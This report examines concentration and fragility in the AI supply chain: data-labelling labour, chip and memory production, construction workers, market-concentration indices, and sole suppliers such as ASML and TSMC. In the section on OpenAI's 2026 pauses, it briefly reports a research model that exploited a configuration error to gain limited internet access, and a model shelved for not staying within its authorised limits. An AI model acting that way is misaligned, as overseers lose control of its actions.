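Julián Posada, a Yale researcher, spent six years interviewing data workers, mostly in Venezuela. One of them, a former computing teacher, earned just over $2 on his first day of labelling images, according to Infobae's summary of an essay by Posada. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, now advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors to assess a model's answers, but no more than $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for Tagalog in the Philippines. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These advertised rates are maximums, and typical earnings may be far lower.

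A few intermediaries handle much of this work. Reuters reported that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, while Turing, which began by recruiting remote programmers, had about $300 million. Mercor has grown fastest since then. By July 2026 its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and it was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At $100 an hour, $4 million would pay 5,000 people for an eight-hour day. Mercor had about 400 full-time staff.

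American intermediaries also supply Chinese laboratories. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with these intermediaries, according to Forbes figures in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese laboratories.

The platforms can drop workers as quickly as they recruit them. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately for any reason. Remotasks, an older Scale platform, shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale first said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers had never received it. Infobae also describes a designer who earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name for $16 an hour.

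Such treatment has not caused a shortage of workers, but it may lower the quality of their work. Workers paid little per task have a reason to let a chatbot do it. In a small experiment, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform had used a language model to write summaries. A developer that pays for human judgement may therefore receive machine output without knowing it.

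### What happened at Scale AI and Mercor

Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale in June 2025 gave Scale's other customers a reason to leave, since their orders showed what they were trying to teach their models. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, the largest customer, planned to cut ties and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Reuters also reported that Microsoft and xAI were preparing to pull back. The following week, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out, but said it had started before the deal. The head of Handshake, a rival, told *Time* that demand for its services had tripled overnight. In July, Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors.

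The customers' models did not get visibly worse. Google released Gemini 3 five months after the deal, and it led several public rankings. OpenAI also stayed at the frontier. Both companies might have done slightly better with an undisturbed supply, but a market leader's largest customers could leave within weeks without losing their position. Both already used other data companies, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a developer with a single supplier.

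Mercor's trouble began in late March 2026, when attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to AI models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach and posted samples of what it said was stolen material. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, according to WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026), but OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked.

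Little else stopped after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, and Mercor's revenue doubled in the four months to July. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). The breach put several competitors' secrets at risk at once, which may be a more serious danger of sharing an intermediary than losing the supply of labour. That supply is easier to restore, because workers can register with another platform and the customer can follow them there.

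### What machines have taken over

AI systems already do much of the routine rating. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on human ratings with models trained on ratings from another AI. People preferred summaries from the models trained on human ratings to those of a model trained on neither 73% of the time, and summaries from the models trained on AI ratings 71% of the time. In 2024 Nvidia reported that other models had written more than 98% of the data for the final training of its Nemotron-4 model. People had labelled only about 20,000 examples. But Nvidia began with answers from a model already trained to follow instructions, so the synthetic data drew on earlier human work.

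Developers may need even less human help when a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of its reasoning model, on problems written by people but without any human examples of how to reason. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

A computer can't as easily judge whether a legal argument is sound or whether a social worker's report would help a child, so developers still pay people to make these judgements. A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Developers would have little reason to spend so much if AI ratings could do the same job. The spending does not prove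 that the experts are indispensable, however, since competing laboratories may pay heavily for a small advantage.

Developers can also reuse records of ordinary work, which still come from people but don't require recruiting anyone to make them. ChinaTalk reports that data companies buy other businesses' code archives, which contain old errors and engineers' fixes. In April 2026 Meta began collecting detailed records of what its employees did at their computers. It stopped in June after the data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

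### Chip-plant workers

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips. In 2026 Samsung's workers demanded a larger share of the profits from AI, and on 23 April more than 30,000 people joined a protest. Their union estimated that output during that night's shift fell by 18% for memory and by 58% for chips made under contract for other companies. Samsung neither confirmed nor denied these figures, according to Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*. Samsung runs three shifts a day, so if the estimate is right, the protest reduced one day's memory production by roughly 6%, and later shifts could recover part of that. Most of the lost memory was of types used in consumer products, according to Kundu's *A Samsung factory strike may push DRAM and NAND prices even higher*.

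The union at Samsung had announced plans for an 18-day strike from 21 May, and more than half of the chip division's staff had signed up a week before it was due to start. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*, Samsung began feeding fewer silicon wafers into its production lines and put some machines on standby before anyone had walked out. An analyst estimated that the lines would need two to three weeks after the strike to return to normal.

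TrendForce, a market research firm, projected a loss of 3% to 4% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Such a percentage depends on the period it covers. If Samsung makes about a third of all DRAM, a complete 36-day halt would remove 3.3% of a year's supply but 13% of a quarter's. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that accelerators need, is also made of DRAM chips. But Samsung reportedly shifted its remaining production towards HBM, so phone and laptop buyers would probably have felt the shortage before AI companies did.

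The strike never took place. Officials threatened to use emergency powers, the labour minister mediated, and the two sides agreed about an hour before the walkout. IBTimes Australia's *Samsung Electronics Union Delays Strike After Tentative Deal* reports that Samsung promised 12% of its chip profits for bonuses over ten years, if profits stay above certain thresholds. Three months later, SK Hynix reached a tentative agreement too. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) calculates that the deal would give about 35,000 employees roughly 700 million won each, or $477,000 at the exchange rate Kundu uses.

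The disputes of 2026 were about money, but danger at work could also drive experienced people away. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that only 29% of the chemical constituents in the chip workplaces surveyed had official exposure limits. A third of the products contained at least one ingredient that the manufacturer kept secret. Workers and doctors cannot easily guard against substances they cannot identify.

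Another small group of engineers maintains the lithography machines that print patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and its engineers work inside its customers' plants. Only about half a dozen chipmakers use these machines in production, so few people outside those companies and ASML have worked on them. A chipmaker that lost its service engineers could not hire replacements from the general labour market.

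### Electricians and builders

Chip plants and data centres also need people whose skills have nothing to do with AI. In June 2026, a strike by drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete in South Korea disrupted work on new Samsung and SK Hynix plants, according to *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026). Ford's managers would have left a cheap, ordinary input like concrete off their list of strategic suppliers.

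Associated Builders and Contractors, a US trade association, estimated that the country's construction industry needed 439,000 additional workers in 2025 and 349,000 in 2026. Contractors have an interest in publicising a shortage, and the figures cover housing and roads as well as data centres. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year over the coming decade, many to replace people who retire or change jobs. AI companies can outbid most other employers for these workers, so hospital and housing projects may wait longer than data centres.

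Specialist installers are harder to find. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked people who could install the equipment. It brought technicians from Taiwan, and production began in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. A battery plant in Georgia gives a rough idea of the effect of suddenly losing such workers. In September 2025 immigration officers detained 475 people there, more than 300 of them South Koreans, and Hyundai's chief executive expected a delay of at least two to three months.

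### Training, location and bargaining power

Higher pay can bring in more data workers within weeks, because schools and hospitals have already trained the people Mercor recruits. Kozak had spent more than a decade learning social work, and she began her first tasks for Mercor two weeks after her interview. By contrast, TSMC sent American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before they worked in Arizona, and an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Higher pay can attract electricians from other sites, but it cannot produce many new ones before today's building projects are due to finish.

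Data workers live in many countries and often work alone at home. Electricians are spread across thousands of employers, although any one site depends on those who can travel to it. Samsung's main chip plants are all within about an hour's drive of Seoul, so one dispute can affect most of its output. Building plants elsewhere would reduce that risk, but *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project* (Fan, 2026) describes union resistance to a planned investment in the south-west.

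Data workers have much less bargaining power than SK Hynix employees. Data workers in California sued Scale and several associates over unpaid wages and expenses, and the defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying that they had broken the law. Lawyers may take up to $4.2 million of it, and the judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026. Under SK Hynix's bonus agreement, $12.5 million would cover the bonuses of only about 26 employees.

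Samsung's workers may find it harder to act together next time. About 18,000 people left the largest union after the May agreement, which gave some chip workers bonuses up to 100 times as large as those of smartphone staff (Tech Times, *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses*, 2026). By November, employees were forming a sixth union (The Korea Herald, *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts*, 2026). Chip workers also have more to lose from a long strike, because it would reduce the AI profits that now fund their bonuses.

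## How few companies can build a frontier system, and what happens when one stops?

A long strike at Samsung would affect every AI company that buys memory chips, while a walkout at one AI laboratory would mostly help its competitors. How much the field loses when a laboratory stops depends on how many others can do the same work. At least three companies can build a frontier system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A looser definition of the frontier would include several more. Meta has computing capacity on a similar scale, SpaceXAI (the AI business that SpaceX acquired as xAI in February 2026) has less, and several Chinese developers compete with much less.

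### Counting chips, customers and models

Unlike a count of companies, the HHI takes their size into account. For AI companies, it ranges from about 360 to more than 5,500, depending on what the shares measure. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives HHIs for cloud services, model usage and model releases, and Cen and colleagues give one for reported relationships between organisations. Epoch AI estimates who owns and uses AI chips but does not calculate an HHI, so the first two rows below are rough calculations from its figures.

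| What the shares measure | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity owned, end of 2025 | about 1,200 | 8 owners |
| AI computing capacity used by five leading laboratories, end of 2025 | about 2,200 | 4.5 laboratories |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 companies |
| Use of models on one platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 developers |
| Models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 developers |
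| Models released, by country, January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries |
| Reported relationships involving computing hardware | 540 | 18 companies |
| Reported relationships involving models | 360 | 28 companies |

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Concentration as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is still moderate, because no single company dominates. Google has about 25% of the world total and Meta about 10%. If the other three split the group's remaining 36% equally, the five contribute about 1,160 points to the index, well below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines.

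Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. That is about a million H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also compares chips by their rated peak speed, which may differ from their speed in use.

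Owners and users are often different companies. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading laboratory used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running its models:

| Laboratory | Millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main sources of capacity |
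|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta, with some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | its own data centres |

These figures vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales records. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave almost the same result. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google DeepMind's interval is so wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and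 its other products. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the data so far cover only large American developers.

If the five laboratories are treated as the whole market, that market looks concentrated, with an HHI of about 2,200. But together they used only about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation. Measured against that total, the five contribute only about 330 points to the HHI. The right figure depends on whether frontier developers could take over the other chips, which now run workloads such as advertising systems, image generators and smaller companies' models. They could probably take over many of these chips, at a price, so this capacity is a kind of reserve for a developer that loses its supplier.

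The reserve may not last. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their use each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30% since the start of the year.

Akimitsu's score for model usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and every other provider had less than 16%. These figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from Anthropic under contract. Chinese developers had about 66% of the usage, a share that is hard to believe for the whole market because OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's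 annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, so an HHI based on revenue would almost certainly be much higher. Akimitsu acknowledges that the platform gives only a snapshot. The cloud score has a similar weakness, since cloud revenue includes websites, databases and many other services besides AI.

The count of model releases uses a looser definition of the frontier. Its 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, more than three a week. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and mid-November 2026, and even that list includes small, cheap ones. The release count also gives every model equal weight, regardless of its capability or how many people use it. An HHI of 490 is therefore evidence that many organisations can train a large model, but it doesn't measure how many could replace OpenAI.

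The country score of 5,539 is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. The fuller 2025 sample, with 79 Chinese and 68 American models, gives a score of a little over 4,000. In both samples, almost all the developers are subject to one of two governments, so having twenty independent companies offers less protection than it seems to if a single government can stop half of them.

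### Who deals with whom

Market shares also leave out the dealings between companies, which Cen and colleagues set out to map. From their network, they selected established relationships between companies and grouped those involving computing hardware separately from those involving models. The hardware group had 740 companies and the model group had 1,204. In both, the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 85% of the links. The HHI is still low because there are so many links that even the best-connected company takes part in only a modest fraction of them.

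Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen since 2022, and two of their three measures support this. The third, the equal-sized equivalent, also rose, but a higher value means less concentration. New companies may have entered at the edge of the network while the busiest ones pulled further ahead.

The study gives better evidence on which companies connect the network. An algorithm sorted the organisations into groups whose members dealt mostly with one another. In the full network, OpenAI fell into a group with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic into one with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei formed the core of another. Cen and colleagues also counted how many organisations each company dealt with outside its own group. In relationships involving models, OpenAI had 213 such partners, Google 177 and Anthropic 168, so customers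 who lost one of them would have others to turn to. In hardware, Nvidia had 165 and AMD, the next highest, had 48.

In these counts, a small pilot project and a contract for a million chips each add one link. TSMC came eighth in the hardware ranking, with 27 outside partners, and ASML did not make the top ten, although both are vital to chipmaking. The method picks out companies with many customers and can easily miss one whose few customers cannot do without it.

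### Suppliers that invest in their customers and compete with them

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it, and develops the Gemini models that compete with it. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Amazon also run their own AI divisions, though these appear less advanced than Google's and Meta's. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold about $26 billion of them privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Anthropic therefore now has shareholders at nearly every stage of its hardware supply.

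A supplier in Google's position could withhold chips from a competitor, but it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. Both laboratories have also found other suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX. The SpaceX deal shows that capacity can move readily between rivals. SpaceXAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of its successor. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year.

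A company with several suppliers can still lose much of its computing capacity in a single physical accident. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, probably nearly all of them for Anthropic. That was roughly 40% of what Anthropic used. A fire or a long power failure there would have left Anthropic looking for replacement capacity at short notice.

A laboratory's failure could also hurt its suppliers. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, about eleven years of revenue for each at current rates. Cloud companies are relying on such commitments as they build data centres. If either laboratory collapsed, its competitors could rent the empty data centres cheaply, which would help them at first. But the cloud companies might also cancel later projects, leaving every developer with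 less new capacity a few years later.

These ties give suppliers a reason to rescue a failing laboratory, or at least to save its work. An article collected by Cen and colleagues reports that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. If the contract survived a bankruptcy, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's existing models after OpenAI closed.

### Shared software

Competing laboratories also use much of the same software. Most AI researchers rarely write code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created and handed to a foundation in 2022. PyTorch can run on other companies' chips, but a developer that switches chips must usually rewrite and retest the parts of its code that have to run fastest.

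How many frontier developers depend on Nvidia is uncertain. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of mentions of AI chips in open research in 2026. That probably overstates Nvidia's position at the frontier, where laboratories publish less about their hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of about 20 million from all makers, or roughly 65%.

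Google is the main exception. It trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, using its own toolkit, JAX. Anthropic also reduces its dependence by using chips from three makers, though its engineers must tune the software separately for each. Using several types of chip also keeps some faults confined to one type. In September 2025, Anthropic traced part of a period of poor answers to an error in the software that translates programs for Google's chips. Copies of its models on the other chips did not have that error.

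If Nvidia closed, installed copies of CUDA would keep working, so software does not run out the way memory chips do. The greater danger is a flaw in a shared program, or a malicious change to it, because every copy would have the same fault. The attack on LiteLLM that exposed Mercor's data reached thousands of companies through one package. In December 2022, an attacker added a malicious component to test versions of PyTorch that people downloaded over five days.

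Even easy repairs can be slow to reach the systems that need them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw it had found in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's programmers had corrected the mistake in February, but they did not realise it was a security hole and did not release a new version at the time. Many systems therefore remained exposed for months after the fix was written.

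### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026, first after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, in September.

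The second interruption came after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, an incident the Press Trust of India dated to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, strengthened its defences, and resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Amar Ujala's list of OpenAI's releases for the year includes two smaller GPT-6.1 models but not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned.

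Anthropic's pauses were partial too. On 31 August 2026, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the disclosure and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

OpenAI's competitors carried on while its training was paused. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released a total of 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, by Amar Ujala's count. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model quality, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on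 another index, according to Parekh.

The pauses hardly mattered to anyone who wanted a better model that autumn, but they are a weak test of what would happen if a leading laboratory disappeared. Developers begin work on a model months before releasing it, so the September and October releases mostly reflect training done before the pauses, and any delay the pauses caused might not appear until 2027. OpenAI also kept its researchers and chips during the pauses. A bankruptcy would free them for rivals to use, so it might delay the field less than a pause of the same length.

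The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI lost the use of a model it had already spent time and computing capacity on. A new flagship was on sale within weeks, and customers could use Google's and Anthropic's models in the meantime.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their reinforcement learning in the same summer because of security concerns. They train their models in similar ways, so a danger that one discovers is likely to exist at the other. A serious enough problem with reinforcement learning could make every careful developer stop at once, and having five laboratories rather than one would then be little help.

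### Losing one company or losing an input they all share

Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of stopping for a year, and that their troubles have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all five stop is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. A sixth laboratory would make it one in a million. Now suppose that all of them need the same input, which has a 2% chance of failing for as long, and that they have no substitute or stock. The chance that they all stop is at least 2%, about two thousand times higher, and a sixth laboratory that needs the same input would not reduce it. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results would remain large for most plausible numbers.

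OpenAI probably uses more computing capacity than any other laboratory, but it used only about 11% of what was operating at the end of 2025. Google and Anthropic already have models of similar quality, so OpenAI's closure might delay the field, but it is hard to see how the delay would last years.

If Nvidia stopped delivering chips, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI would all be affected at once. None could easily make up the loss by taking supply from the others, and all four would turn to the same alternatives, chiefly Google's and Amazon's chips. Google would be in the strongest position because it has its own chips, software and data centres. But TSMC manufactures Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so an accident at TSMC could leave even Google without new ones.

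## Which machines and materials come from only one or a few suppliers?

TSMC handles one step in the long supply chain from quartz to a working data centre. It buys silicon, machines and chemicals from other companies, and combines its processors with memory that others make. The accelerators it delivers cannot run without a building and a power line. The number of suppliers ranges from many at some steps to only one at others.

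### Silicon and design software

Smelters heat quartz, one of the most common minerals, with carbon to make silicon metal. Chemical companies then purify the metal until fewer than about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Wafer makers melt the purified silicon, draw out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers 300 millimetres across. China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, according to Akimitsu, but most of that goes into aluminium, solar panels and silicones, so chipmakers could outbid other users for the little they need. Five companies sell 90% of the wafers. The crucible that holds the molten silicon is harder to replace because it must be made of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

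Chip designers such as Nvidia plan their circuits with programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, three companies that together have 74% of the market. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand. The programs contain detailed rules for the factory that will make the chip. A designer that changed programs halfway through would have to repeat months of checks, although it would have two other large suppliers to choose from.

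### How an EUV machine works, and why one company makes it

The factory builds up the chip in dozens of layers. For each one, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The smallest feature it can print in one pass is roughly

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k₁ depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best older machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres. A chipmaker can print finer patterns on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes more machine time and ruins more chips.

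No lamp produces enough light of 13.5 nanometres. The machine therefore shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. The German company Trumpf makes the laser. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors and coats them with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, what remains is

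0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or 2%. This is why the light source has to be so powerful. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth. Zeiss compares them to a mirror the size of Germany whose highest bump is a tenth of a millimetre. While the light is on, the machine moves the wafer and the patterned plate in opposite directions, and each new layer has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres.

ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up in the meantime. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, because they needed the machine and none wanted to carry the risk alone. A new competitor would need equally patient customers, but these customers already have a machine that works. The market is also small.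 ASML booked sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024, at roughly $200 million each. The competitor would also need replacements for Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply their EUV parts only to ASML. ASML also owns nearly a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business.

ASML's lithography machines last for many years. If ASML stopped delivering them, chipmakers would first lose the ability to expand. They could keep printing chips on the machines they own for as long as they had spare parts and people to service them. But a plant uses up wafers and chemicals every day, so it needs a steady supply of both to keep running.

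### Processor, memory and package

Akimitsu attributes 92% of the most advanced chip production to Taiwan, but that figure is for capacity in 2019. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, put Taiwan's share of capacity for processors finer than 10 nanometres at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%. Taiwan's share is much higher for AI processors. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. TSMC will run that process only in Taiwan until its second Arizona plant starts production, which it expects in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Taiwan therefore makes nearly all of the newest accelerator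 processors outside China, where Huawei relies on a domestic manufacturer, SMIC.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a stack of DRAM chips with thousands of vertical connections running through it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in quantity, and SK Hynix has about 57% of the market. According to The Decoder, it takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, and the next generation could take nearly four times as much.

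Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, both sit on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC does about 90% of this work. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports that TSMC flies the wafers it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging because it has no packaging plant elsewhere. Accelerators with American-made processors therefore still depend on Taiwan.

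Chip packages are growing quickly. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, so designers who want a larger processor put several chips side by side in one package. TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times that area and plans one 14 times as large for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer holds at most 14 interposers of the present size and at most five of the larger size. With the larger packages, TSMC could double the number of wafers it packages and still deliver fewer accelerators, though each would contain far more computing capacity.

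The interposer sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. Several companies in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Austria make substrates, but they buy some materials from the same suppliers. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, weaves most of the special glass cloth that keeps a substrate flat. Silicon and ordinary circuit board expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the board until its connections crack. Larger packages bend more, so they depend more on good cloth.

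### Servers and electricity

Foxconn, Quanta and several other companies assemble accelerators into servers. The work is demanding, particularly now that many servers need liquid cooling, but a customer can usually move an order from one assembler to another.

A large data centre needs transformers to lower the voltage from transmission lines, and manufacturers build the biggest ones to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in 2025. A developer that wants its own power station will probably look for a gas turbine. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large ones, and only a few foundries can cast the blades for the turbines' hottest section.

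Akimitsu does not give the grid an HHI, because the constraint is a queue rather than a supplier's market share. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. A new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. These delays apply to new supply, but a data centre is a customer and can connect sooner where the local grid has power to spare. It can also generate its own power, as SpaceXAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

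### Concentration on one scale

Akimitsu's main contribution is to put these inputs on a common scale. Machines, packaging and refined minerals score highest, above the AI companies that get most of competition authorities' attention.

| Input | Largest supplier or suppliers | HHI | Shares by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | company |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | country |
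| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | company |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 | country |
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | 7,590 | country |
| Tungsten | China, 79% | 6,242 | country |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | company |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, 74% | 2,030 | company |

The last column matters when comparing rows. Packaging and rare-earth processing have the same score, but a fire at TSMC could stop most packaging, while a fire at one Chinese refinery would leave the others running, although the Chinese government could decide to stop them all. Akimitsu acknowledges this difference but still treats the scores as a single scale.

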